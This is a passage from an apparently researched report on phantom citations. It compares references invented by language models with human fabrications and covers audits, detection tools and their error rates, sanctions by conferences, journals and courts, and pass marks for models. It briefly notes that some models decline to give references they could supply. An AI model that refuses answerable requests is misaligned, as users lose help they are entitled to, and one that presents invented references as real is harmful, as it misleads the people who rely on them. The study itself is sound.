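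| Real and false details mixed | 27 | The authors of a real 2020 paper, with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier of an unrelated paper | 4 | A working arXiv number that leads to different authors and a different title |
| Unfinished placeholder | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title only | 1 | A paper on language models credited to "Nanda, N.", who may be a real researcher in that field |

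The figure of 66% is less reliable than it looks. Ansari classified the references alone and defined total fabrication as having no overlap with any real work, including its identifiers. But at least one reference described as a total fabrication carries the arXiv number of a real paper. Ansari also reports that all 100 phantoms combined two kinds of fault, but the procedure guaranteed this result by assigning a main and a secondary fault to every reference.

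Denny and colleagues found a lower share, 13 of 30, but they had searched for real titles with the wrong authors, which would raise the share of mixed references. A search for nonexistent titles, like Zhao and colleagues', would find hardly any mixed references. The true split between wholly invented and mixed phantoms is therefore uncertain, but both kinds are common.

The mixed kind has close human parallels, such as the overview that people credited to Gerard Salton after confusing two of his real articles. Wholly invented references are harder to match with human accidents. The clearest human examples are Elsevier's sample reference, which was never meant to deceive, and the books deceptively credited in Appletons' to nonexistent missionaries.

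Models may occasionally repeat an existing phantom. One NeurIPS paper cites "Neuralrgb-d", a supposed 2022 conference paper that also appears in the first version of an earlier preprint by Beltran and colleagues. Ansari suggests that a model learned the phantom from that preprint during training. It seems more likely that the NeurIPS authors, or a tool with web search, copied the reference directly, because the preprint dates from December 2024, only a year before the conference, and a model would have had to reproduce one entry from a single reference list. Copying also spread Dr Uplavici's name.

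People invented sources before AI, but invented sources probably now make up a larger share of phantom citations. Many of the best-known phantom citations made by people spread because hundreds of people copied one mistake, whereas a model can give each author a different invented source.

### One phantom many times, or many phantoms once

If models invent references afresh, they should seldom produce the same phantom twice. Xu and colleagues tested this by sending each model the same request between four and twelve times. Their stability score is

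S = 1 − (distinct titles / total references),

so each title appeared 1/(1 − S) times on average.

| Model | Appearances per real title | Appearances per invented title |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| Phi-4 | 1.2 | 1.01 |

The models repeatedly cited real papers and made up the other references. People using different models and prompts should get even less repetition. However, models can produce the same title without repeating the whole reference. The 41 citations of "Education governance and datafication" count as one phantom by title, but at least 30 by complete reference.

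No audit reports how many papers cite each AI-era phantom reference. The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' list of the invalid references that recurred most often in the conference papers they studied. Its ten titles account for 48 of the 739 invalid references, and the least frequent of the ten appeared twice. If no other title appeared more than twice, the remaining 691 references contain at least 346 titles. That brings the total to at least 356 titles, with an average of at most about 2.1 citations each.

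That limit covers both garbled references and phantoms over all six years combined. It may be too low, because the software accepted titles it found through Google Scholar, which is likely to have a record of a much-copied phantom. Zhao and colleagues' audit has a similar weakness, so neither study was likely to detect a phantom copied as often as Van der Geer.

The most repeated item on Xu and colleagues' list is AugMix, a real paper that 16 papers cited under a wrong title. Google Scholar shows 220 citations of that version. Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. As with Elsevier's template, a single faulty source gave many authors the same error without the need for a language model.

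Zhao and colleagues see signs that AI-era phantoms are starting to spread too. Since 2024 there has been a steep rise in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations. But Google Scholar can list a phantom after indexing only the paper where it first appeared, so the rise could come from more invention without more copying.

Machine phantoms probably do recur less often than human ones, but the evidence is lopsided because most human phantoms that appeared only once went unrecorded. A fairer comparison would take phantoms that auditors have already confirmed, such as GPTZero's 100, and count how many papers cite each one every year.

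### Would a reader notice?

Phantom citations invented by AI usually fit the subject of the paper that cites them. Of the 66 references that Ansari called total fabrications, 50 had titles that sounded right for the field. By contrast, anyone who read the title of the Van der Geer reference would have seen that it didn't belong.

Other human phantoms were just as convincing. Salton's colleagues believed his nonexistent overview was real because they would have expected him to write it. A model's guess is plausible for a similar reason, because it combines names and words that usually go with the subject. Some machine phantoms are also crude. NeurIPS assigns three to five reviewers to each paper, and a citation to "Firstname Lastname" still reached print, so passing review is weak evidence that a phantom was hard to spot.

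Large samples reveal patterns that a reader can't see in a single reference. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. Zhao and colleagues found that names in phantom citations were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing author. They also found that phantom citations list fewer authors and less often place a senior researcher last, which is the convention in many fields.

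Machine-made phantom citations, then, do not differ sharply in plausibility from human ones. But a convincing phantom used to require a knowledgeable person with a faulty memory or a patient forger, whereas a newcomer to a field can now get one from a model without knowing enough to doubt it.

### Intent and indifference

A reference doesn't show what its author intended. Retraction Watch reports Topaz's view that many of the phantoms in his audit "are likely honest mistakes", since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. A reader replied that "honest" is too generous, because failing to confirm that a source exists borders on recklessness. Some cases look worse. Topaz told 林 about 11 papers that one journal published within a year, all with the same two names among their authors. They contained 15 phantoms and covered several unrelated fields.

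Some philosophers locate the difference in the model instead of the author. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that a model's false statements should be called "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than "hallucinations" or "lies". Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. According to Hicks and colleagues, a program like ChatGPT can't care about truth, and its designers built it to produce text that looks like a factual claim. On this view, the same process would produce both invented and correct references.

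One reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's idea applies to agents and a language model isn't one. Frankfurt's wording supports the objection. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to, and a program without aims can't try to do that.

Hicks and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. "Hard" bullshit requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, while "soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. That avoids the objection but makes the label much less informative, because it also fits SCIgen, which filled sentence patterns with random jargon. The label doesn't explain why a language model so often gives real references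 when SCIgen made its references up.

The description from Hicks and colleagues doesn't predict very well how models handle references, although they also say it is a better way to predict how these systems behave. Models repeat real titles more consistently than invented ones, and some decline to answer when they can't supply a reference, though they also decline when they could. This doesn't prove that a model cares about truth, but its behaviour does vary with whether it has information about a paper, and calling it "indifferent" doesn't help a reader judge which references to doubt.

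Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that machine fabrication is a new kind of failure. An author who copies a reference without opening the source is also indifferent to whether the work exists. The contributor to Appletons' who wrote about both real and imaginary people, and was paid by the space he filled, may have been just as indifferent.

Machine fabrication is newer in that an honest author can now print a reference that someone would once have had to make up deliberately. This had happened before, when authors left Elsevier's sample reference in their papers, but it took an unusual accident. Now it can happen whenever an author asks a chatbot for a reference and doesn't check it.

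### Who cites phantoms, and who gets the credit

Phantom citations are spread thinly over many papers. Over the period that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of arXiv papers with a small proportion of untraceable references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. They conclude that a few bad authors can't explain the problem.

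The rise amounts to about 360 lightly affected papers and ten heavily affected ones in every 10,000, but each heavily affected paper contains many more phantoms. If all of these papers had arXiv's average of 30 references, the ten would contain at least 150 untraceable references, and the 360 would contain between 360 and 1,080. The ten would then account for at least 12% of the total, and possibly 30% or more. The pattern is similar at NeurIPS, where 49 of the 53 affected papers had one or two phantoms each, and the other four contained between 25 and 31 of the 100 phantoms.

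Authors who cite phantoms tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues compared papers with untraceable references to others from the same field and month, and adjusted for ordinary matching errors. Last authors whose papers contained phantoms had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by single authors and small teams also had higher rates of phantoms.

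By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with AI helping inexperienced authors publish more, but the way they counted publications suggests a simpler explanation. According to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the earlier count covers everything an author published before 2023, while the later one covers only 2025. Someone who began publishing in 2022 would be far behind on the first count and might be level on the second, with or without AI.

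No comparable figures exist for phantom citations made by humans, so we can't say whether inexperienced authors were always more likely to make them. The Salton case suggests they weren't, since experts spread that phantom citation.

Phantom citations also favor researchers who are already prominent. When the name in a phantom citation matched a real researcher, that person had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers in comparable real references. Some of this difference may come from how Zhao and colleagues matched names. They built each researcher's record from all papers under the same name that were close in subject to the citing paper, so a common name that a model made up could combine the work of several real people and inflate the counts. But the general tendency is plausible, because a model has seen prominent names more often. People do the same when they credit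 a half-remembered idea to the best-known person in the field.

The bias seems to extend to real references. Zhao and colleagues found that the genuine references in papers with phantoms also favoured prominent authors. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice of real papers directly. They gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many references as each one has. They discarded every reference they couldn't match to a real work, which left nearly 800 of the papers with none. When they repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, only 89 papers had none left.

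Mobini and colleagues then trained software to tell the model's lists from the human ones, where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the software could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| How the listed works cite one another | 61% |
| The meaning of the titles, simpler method | 83% |
| The meaning of the titles, more elaborate method | 93% |

The references GPT-4o suggests are connected to each other much as a person's are, but they differ in content. Earlier studies by the same group found that models tend to suggest much-cited papers, papers with short titles and papers by small teams. People also favour famous papers, so the model partly exaggerates a human habit. About 6% of its suggestions were published after the paper that was supposed to cite them, which should be much rarer in a human list.

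The 93% applies to whole lists that a model wrote from memory. If an author takes three references from a chatbot and finds forty unaided, the list will show much weaker signs of AI use. These methods probably can't distinguish most mixed lists from human ones.

Neither the spread of phantom citations across papers nor their attribution to famous names is clearly new. Their link with inexperienced authors may be new, but nobody has measured it for the period before language models.

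### Half a cent per phantom

Machine and human fabrication differ most in cost. Xu and colleagues spent about $800 on their test and received 166,876 invalid references, which comes to about half a cent each even if the real references they also received are counted as free. If a person earning $30 an hour needed two minutes to make up a convincing reference, each one would cost a dollar, or about 200 times as much.

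Checking references has not become easier to the same extent. If the assistants who reviewed Xu and colleagues' flagged references worked full time, they spent roughly one hour on each reference, across at least two checks.

Copying a phantom citation has always taken little effort, but it doesn't create new ones. SCIgen has been able to generate fake bibliographies with little effort since 2005, but it puts them in nonsense papers that are of no use to an honest author. A language model can invent new citations just as easily in text that an honest author might use, and no human source of phantom citations combines these features.

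| Source | New phantom each time | Suits the citing text | Author can be honest | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover sample reference (Van der Geer) | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Half-remembered paper (Salton) | Yes, before others copy it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paid contributor (Appletons') | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SCIgen | Yes | Only at a glance | No | Yes |
| Language model | Mostly | Usually | Yes | Yes |

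Appletons' is the strongest evidence against treating machine fabrication as a new kind of failure, because its forger worked much like a model. He redated a real grammar and attributed it to an invented missionary, which Ansari would class as a mixture of real and false details. The way his editors checked and paid him did not favour real sources over false ones. But he had to invent each life himself, and his 44 supposed Jesuits yielded only about a hundred untraceable works. At the rate Xu and colleagues paid, the same number of phantom citations from a model would cost about 50 cents.

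## How reliably can phantom citations be detected, and what happens to those who submit them?

Because checking references by hand is so slow, journals and conferences increasingly use software to look for phantom citations. A checker usually works in four steps:

1. It parses the reference list, splitting each reference into authors, title, year and other details.
2. It looks up the title or identifier in databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex, and sometimes on the open web.
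3. It compares the printed details with the closest record it finds.
4. It decides whether the reference is real.

Each step can go wrong. Journals format references in many ways, and Naddaf and Quill report that a tool may fail to recognise a real reference because of its formatting. Lookups miss company reports, articles in regional journals and books without a DOI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, reports that when it screened submissions for its 2026 meeting, the software flagged real works in other languages because authors had translated the titles into English (ICLR, 2026).

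A checker can compare references too strictly or too loosely. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses a language model to compare the details. Replacing the model with exact text matching made the checker wrongly flag roughly half of the genuine references. A looser comparison accepts abbreviations and small typing errors, but also an invented title that differs from a real one by a word.

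Most checkers must call each reference real or fake, even without good evidence either way. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) proposes a third verdict for unresolved cases, which would suit an obscure book that no database lists. In Tay's test of academic search tools, all seven references that a checker marked as suspicious were real. One was a paper called "Cite Unseen" that a search tool had exported as "Unseen".

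### Two tests of the checkers

To measure a checker's errors, testers need references that they already know to be real or fake. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, put together 2,526 references, with the fakes divided into 14 types. They took nearly all the genuine ones from papers at five AI conferences between 2021 and 2023, and made most of the fakes by altering real references. These are some of their results on the largest part of the test:

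| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| Rule-based program, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

The models listed alone judged each reference from memory. Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more fakes, but it also flagged more genuine references. Kim and colleagues explain that the model tended to flag a reference if even one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real papers. The combination in the last row avoids this because the program settles the clear cases and passes only the rest to the model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its results as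 an upper bound.

These error rates are unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the instructions changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A later audit also corrected the answer key, reclassifying 27 entries in this part of the test as real papers.

Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on two sets of references. The first contained 2,500 fake references and 3,586 genuine ones. Their own checker caught every fake but wrongly flagged 167 genuine references (4.7%). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 fakes (91%) and flagged no genuine references, so it seems safer for anyone worried about false accusations.

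The second set, taken from real manuscripts, suggests otherwise. GPT-5.2 caught 78% of the 467 fakes there but wrongly flagged 1,380 of the 2,889 genuine references (48%). Shi and colleagues' checker again caught every fake and wrongly flagged 100 genuine references (3.5%). The genuine references in the first set came from official records, so they were probably much tidier than those in manuscripts. Tidiness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged more of the genuine references in the first set (94%) than in the second (26%).

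GPTZero's commercial checker caught 72% of the fakes in both sets. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that their artificial fakes are realistic. But the checker also flagged 18% of the genuine references in the first set as fake and 47% in the second, so the genuine references in the first set were apparently not realistic.

Even the 47% is a poor guide to how GPTZero performs in ordinary use. Naddaf and Quill report that the company screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for manual checking, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. The company may have used a stricter standard for flagging at the conference, or filtered its results before counting them.

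Both tests also count some garbled citations as fakes. When Kim and colleagues counted it as a false alarm to flag a real work cited with wrong details, their rule-based program did better alone than combined with a language model. A conference therefore has to decide which errors to punish before choosing a checker.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 0.4% of references are phantoms, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in August 2025. Out of 10,000 references, 40 are phantoms and 9,960 are genuine. A checker that catches every phantom and flags 4.7% of genuine references will raise 40 correct alarms and about 465 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. In general,

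share of alarms that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of references that are phantoms, d is the share of phantoms the checker catches, and f is its false-positive rate. If p is only 0.03%, the rate of untraceable references that Xu and colleagues found in conference papers, the same checker is right in about 0.6% of its alarms.

Kim and colleagues did this calculation with 2% of references fake. About 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's alarms would then be correct, the best result for any checker they had not helped to design. But 2% is high for published papers, and at 0.4%, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. At that lower rate, even a checker that caught every phantom would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4% for half its alarms to be correct.

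A checker whose alarms are mostly false can still save a lot of work, since in the example someone has to look up only about 505 references instead of 10,000. The danger is acting on an alarm before anyone has checked it. If a paper has 40 genuine references and the checker has a 4.7% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 85%. To wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of such papers, the whole process, including human checks, would need a false-positive rate below about 0.025% per reference.

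In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain authors. A historian who cites many old books will get several, while someone who cites only recent journal articles may get none. Fewer honest authors would face an alarm than the 85% figure implies, but those who work with obscure sources would face them repeatedly.

Looking at whole papers helps, because phantom citations cluster too. For Nature's analysis, the company Grounded AI ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by the number of serious errors in their references and how typical those errors were of AI. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 and only genuine references in 22, so more than a fifth of even the highest-ranked publications were false alarms. They could not settle the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages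 other than English.

### Old papers as a control

A false-positive rate from a benchmark may not apply to a particular journal, whose authors cite different kinds of work. The journal can get a better estimate by running the checker on papers it published before 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so hardly any of those papers can contain references from a chatbot, and people produced few phantoms on their own. If about 0.02% of the references in the old papers are phantoms and the checker flags 1% of those references, at least 98% of the flags are false alarms.

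People who test AI-text detectors already use old documents to estimate false-positive rates. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), one detector marked 12 of more than 10,000 peer reviews from 2022 as edited by AI, a false-positive rate of about 0.1% if all 12 were mistakes. NeurIPS's detector flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.3%.

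A very accurate reference checker makes the control sample of old references harder to interpret. If it flags only 0.1% of them, phantoms made by people could account for a fifth of the flagged references, and someone has to look up each one to find out.

Databases also cover older works better than recent ones, and models that judge references from memory also do worse on recent works. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% when Kim and colleagues tested it on papers from 2024 and 2025. A control sample may therefore make a checker look more accurate than it will be on new submissions. Comparing only references to works at least three years old would help, but it would miss many phantoms because models often give invented references recent dates.

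### Is one phantom enough?

In 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work containing "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to change a summary. After the ban, he said, authors would have to get their papers accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers.

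One phantom can be enough for a ban, because the rule sets no minimum, but it has to prove that nobody checked the AI output. Some do, such as the references with arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX" that Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. No author could have copied those numbers from a real paper. They also list a real paper with two authors missing and one added, an error a person could easily have made. A single plausible phantom falls between these two cases. An author might have copied it from someone else's reference list, as people did with Salton's overview, and it would then show carelessness but not unchecked AI output.

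Jim Miller, an economist, told Times Higher Education for its article *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* that the penalty is too severe, and that relying on a chatbot for references deserves something like a speeding ticket. The ban would also be hard to enforce widely. If each affected paper had two phantom citations, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 would imply nearly 1,700 such papers on arXiv that month, and arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible. It could hardly investigate that many cases, so the ban will probably fall mainly on authors who leave obvious traces.

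ICLR treated one confirmed phantom, or one reference with "egregiously incorrect" details, as enough to reject a submission without further review. Its software raised many false alarms, so an area chair (a senior member of the reviewing team) checked each flagged reference, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper, and authors could appeal.

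ICLR has not said how many papers it rejected for phantom citations. Its programme chairs told Nature that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. The conference rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking rules of any kind, so even if all of those had flagged citations, more than a fifth of the flagged manuscripts were not rejected on such grounds. The checks must have cleared some of them, and others may have been withdrawn first.

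The Association for Computational Linguistics went further and rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Its statement gives no minimum number of phantom citations, and the rule applies whether a person or a model invented the reference. Such a rule would also have affected authors before AI. At the rate Xu and colleagues found in conference papers from 2020 to 2024, about 115 to 175 of ICLR's submissions would have had an untraceable reference even if nobody had used a chatbot, although some of the cited works would have been real.

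NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication over a single phantom citation, but it doesn't have to. Its 2025 policy on language models allows revocation and gives the use of unverified AI references as an example of a violation. After GPTZero published its list, the conference told Fortune (2026) that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a model to format a citation. Jessica (2026) mocks that response in the title of a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*. The defence is reasonable for a garbled citation to a paper the author has read, but weaker for an invented paper, which can't have informed the research. The conference's 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) keeps revocation as a possible penalty for ethics violations.

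Journals also differ in how they handle phantom citations. Springer Nature told Nature that it withdraws any submission found to contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. One Taylor & Francis editor bars the authors from resubmitting the paper to her journal. For published work, the number of phantoms seems to matter more. The dental journal corrected its single false reference to Cabanac, but Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references.

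In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis (2026) first suggests that authors embed in each paper the official record for every reference with a DOI, so that a program can compare the reference with the record. This would make many checks quick and accurate, but only 46% of the genuine references in Kim and colleagues' test had a DOI, and people would still have to check the rest. Spinellis sets no threshold and proposes no penalty.

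Spinellis then argues that checking references is the wrong goal. A long reference list used to show that an author knew the field, he writes, but anyone can now produce one with AI. He wants conferences to ask for fewer references, each needed to support a claim, and a record of how the authors searched the literature. Shorter lists would reduce both phantoms and false alarms, but they would also make it harder to trace where ideas came from. A record of an AI-assisted search also doesn't prove that anyone read the results.

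### Invented cases in court

US courts could punish false citations long before chatbots. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a filing, so they could be penalized for citing an invented case no matter who invented it.

Documented examples from before 2023 are hard to find, and the clearest one involves real court decisions. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), an appeals court upheld the formal reprimand of a government lawyer who had quoted decisions but left out passages that went against her argument. By the standards used for journals, this is a quotation error rather than a phantom citation.

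In the best-known case involving AI, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after the other side and the judge could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, and made clear that the outcome might have been different if they had admitted the mistake promptly. A lawyer who makes one honest mistake and quickly corrects it may therefore receive a lighter penalty than an ICLR author who submits a paper with one phantom citation.

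Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions involving material that AI made up. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, and some concern false quotations or other errors, so the total can't be read as the number of lawyers who cited phantoms. The database also leaves out phantoms that no court noticed, and it doesn't record the total number of filings, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per filing.

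No comparable count exists for the years before 2023, because nobody was collecting examples of phantom citations. Some may have gone unnoticed, since a judge who couldn't find a cited case might have assumed a typing error and moved on. The rate may well have been low, since a case citation gives a volume and page that are easy to look up, and the opposing lawyer has a reason to do so.

Researchers could measure the rate of phantom citations in legal briefs before AI by looking up every case cited in a random sample of briefs filed before 2022. They would need a large sample, because even if they checked 10,000 citations and found no phantoms, the true rate could still be nearly 0.04%, about twice the rate at computing conferences before AI.

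## How should human baselines set the pass mark for a model?

Conferences and courts act on phantom citations after someone has found them. A company that releases a model, or a hospital that lets its staff use one, has to decide in advance how many are acceptable. It could use at least four standards:

1. The model produces phantoms no more often than people published them before language models.
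2. It does as well as a careful professional given the same task.
3. It produces almost none, because looking up a reference is cheap.
4. The total harm from its phantoms stays below a set limit.

### The case for and against each standard

One advantage of setting the pass mark at parity with published human work is that the data exist. Before AI, about 0.02% of references at leading computing conferences were phantoms, and a model that matched this rate would not increase the share of phantoms in the literature. But estimates for different fields and methods run from 0.001% to 0.1%, so a developer who can choose the baseline can make the test a hundred times easier. The published rate is also measured after checking, which makes it a harsh standard for a model's raw output. The 0.02% was what remained after people had checked as much as they had time for. Nobody decided that it was acceptable,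 and hardly any readers knew about it.

Comparing a model with a careful professional is closer to how people judge work they pay for. Hjørland's *Known item search* describes fairly exactly what such a professional does. Large libraries used to train staff to verify references, and if a search on the obvious details failed, the staff moved on to bigger catalogues. In hard cases, a searcher tries each detail on its own, in case one of them is wrong. A reference that has plenty of detail and still can't be found counts as a "bibliographical ghost".

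Hjørland tried to verify a reference from ChatGPT-4o to an article in the journal Kybernetes on "The Neglected MacKay-McCulloch Exchange". The volume, issue and year agreed with each other, but the article wasn't on the pages given, and a search for the title found nothing. When Hjørland pointed out the error, the chatbot gave the same title with a different issue number, which was also wrong.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody has measured how often a careful professional lets a phantom citation through. The closest case is the journal in Lichter's 1989 comparison that employed a full-time reference checker and had no errors. If it supplied a quarter of his 148 references, its true error rate could still have been as high as 8%. Careful professionals are also unusual, so an evaluator who sets out to measure them can easily end up measuring average ones. Hjørland writes that libraries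 no longer verify references as formally as they once did, and 76.7% of the reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed did not check references thoroughly.

The argument for a pass mark near zero is that human error rates partly reflect the effort of checking. Sassen had to visit twelve libraries, whereas software can query several databases in seconds. Zhao and colleagues argue that carefully produced scholarly work should contain almost no references to works that don't exist.

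An experiment with web links suggests that a simple lookup can prevent most broken links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, three models with web search also got a tool that tested whether the links in their answers worked. The share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links failed.

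A lookup can't settle every case, though. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block software. A model that drops every reference it can't confirm will tend to drop old books and articles from regional journals. "Almost none" also has to be defined as a number, because no test can show that a rate is exactly zero.

The fourth standard takes account of how much a model writes and what its phantoms do. If N is the number of references it writes each day and p is its phantom rate, then

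expected daily harm = N × p × (c × a + (1 − c) × s),

where c is the chance that someone catches a phantom in time, a is the cost of catching it, and s is the average harm from one that nobody catches. The first three standards treat a phantom in a school essay like one in a treatment guideline, and a model that writes a hundred references a day like one that writes a million.

This standard is the hardest to apply. The value of s is mostly guesswork, and c may fall as users come to trust a model. A limit on total harm also allows a small company to sell a worse model than a large one, and a large company could avoid the limit by dividing its users among several models. The limit makes sense for a regulator concerned with the whole literature, but it doesn't help a single user, who cares about p, not N.

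For a model that can search, a phantom citation rate near zero seems the best starting point for the pass mark, because the human rate reflects the effort of checking sources, which software has largely removed. The human baselines are then most useful as a minimum standard. A model that does worse than people with the same resources isn't ready for the task, regardless of how much total harm it causes.

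### Which people should a model be compared with?

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and software the same task and allowing for differences between them, such as fatigue and past experience. For references, the right comparison depends on what the model is allowed to use and whether anyone has checked its output.

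| What the test measures | Fair human comparison | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model answering from memory | People writing references without looking anything up | None for phantoms |
| A model with search | Authors with a library and the web, on the same topics | Sassen and Abt: 0.3% to 0.4% not found, before web search |
| A finished paper written with a model's help | Papers from before 2023 in the same field, checked in the same way | About 0.02% at leading computing conferences |

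The gap in the first row matters most, because many of the highest phantom rates come from models answering from memory. Nobody seems to have published the same test with people, but researchers could borrow the design of *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which had 38 models each list ten references on 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model, scored 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy and relevance on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout. People might show a different pattern, since a specialist in rural schools may know most of those 32 works.

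A human version could work like this:

1. Recruit researchers from several fields who have no part in running the study, and record their experience.
2. Put them in a supervised room without books, phones or a network. Give each person two topics, one from their own field and one from outside it, and ask for ten references on each. All 24 topics would mean 240 references, and tired people would look worse than they are.
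3. Require half of them to fill in every detail, as the models had to, and let the other half leave blanks or stop early.
4. Put the human and model references into the same format, mix them, and have checkers who don't know the source sort them into correct, garbled and phantom.
5. Ask each participant which work they had in mind for every reference that the checkers couldn't find.

The third step could change the result a lot. A researcher who half remembers an article might write "Okafor, something on night shifts, about 2011", which nobody would call a phantom. If the instructions require a full title, the same researcher may make one up, and so may a model. The fifth step would provide a way to tell a badly garbled reference from an invented one, which Sassen and Abt lacked.

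The checking would need people as well as software. Smith and colleagues compared their automatic checker with 301 human ratings. It never accepted a fake, but in 17 cases it failed to confirm a real paper. Each of those 17 references had at least one wrong detail, and references that people only half remember would probably have many more.

With 100 participants and 20 references each, the study could measure a phantom rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between references from the same person. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) is a precedent for matching human and model memory tests. It describes a repeat of Shepard's 1967 memory experiment with models in place of people. The design was the same, with 600 sentences to study, but the sentences were new.

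A model with search should be compared with authors who have a library, the same topics and a stated amount of time. One existing test needs only a human group to make this comparison. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* put four cardiology questions to five tools and checked every reference by hand. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if searches for its DOI and title led to no source, and treated garbled references to real articles separately. Librarians could answer the same questions under the same rules, although four questions are too few to measure a low rate. Until someone does this, Sassen's and Abt's figures are the nearest substitute, but they are probably too lenient as a pass mark because the authors Sassen and Abt checked had no web search.

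A comparison of finished papers from before and after AI needs the same field and the same checking method, because a more thorough search lowers the apparent rate of phantom citations. A journal could mix references from its 2019 and 2026 papers in random order and have the same people search for every cited work. The checkers might guess the period from the dates of the cited works, so it would help to include only references dated before 2019.

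Evaluators often leave out details readers need to judge a human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. Cowley and colleagues mention a claim that a model classified images better than humans, which rested on one person's answers. Time matters at least as much for references, because an author with five minutes may copy them from a search results page, while one with a day may open every article.

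*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, has a checklist that would also suit tests of models' references. Developers should report how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and model tests. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgment. Anyone who now reports a phantom rate for a model working from memory has no human baseline to compare it with.

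### How many references does a test need?

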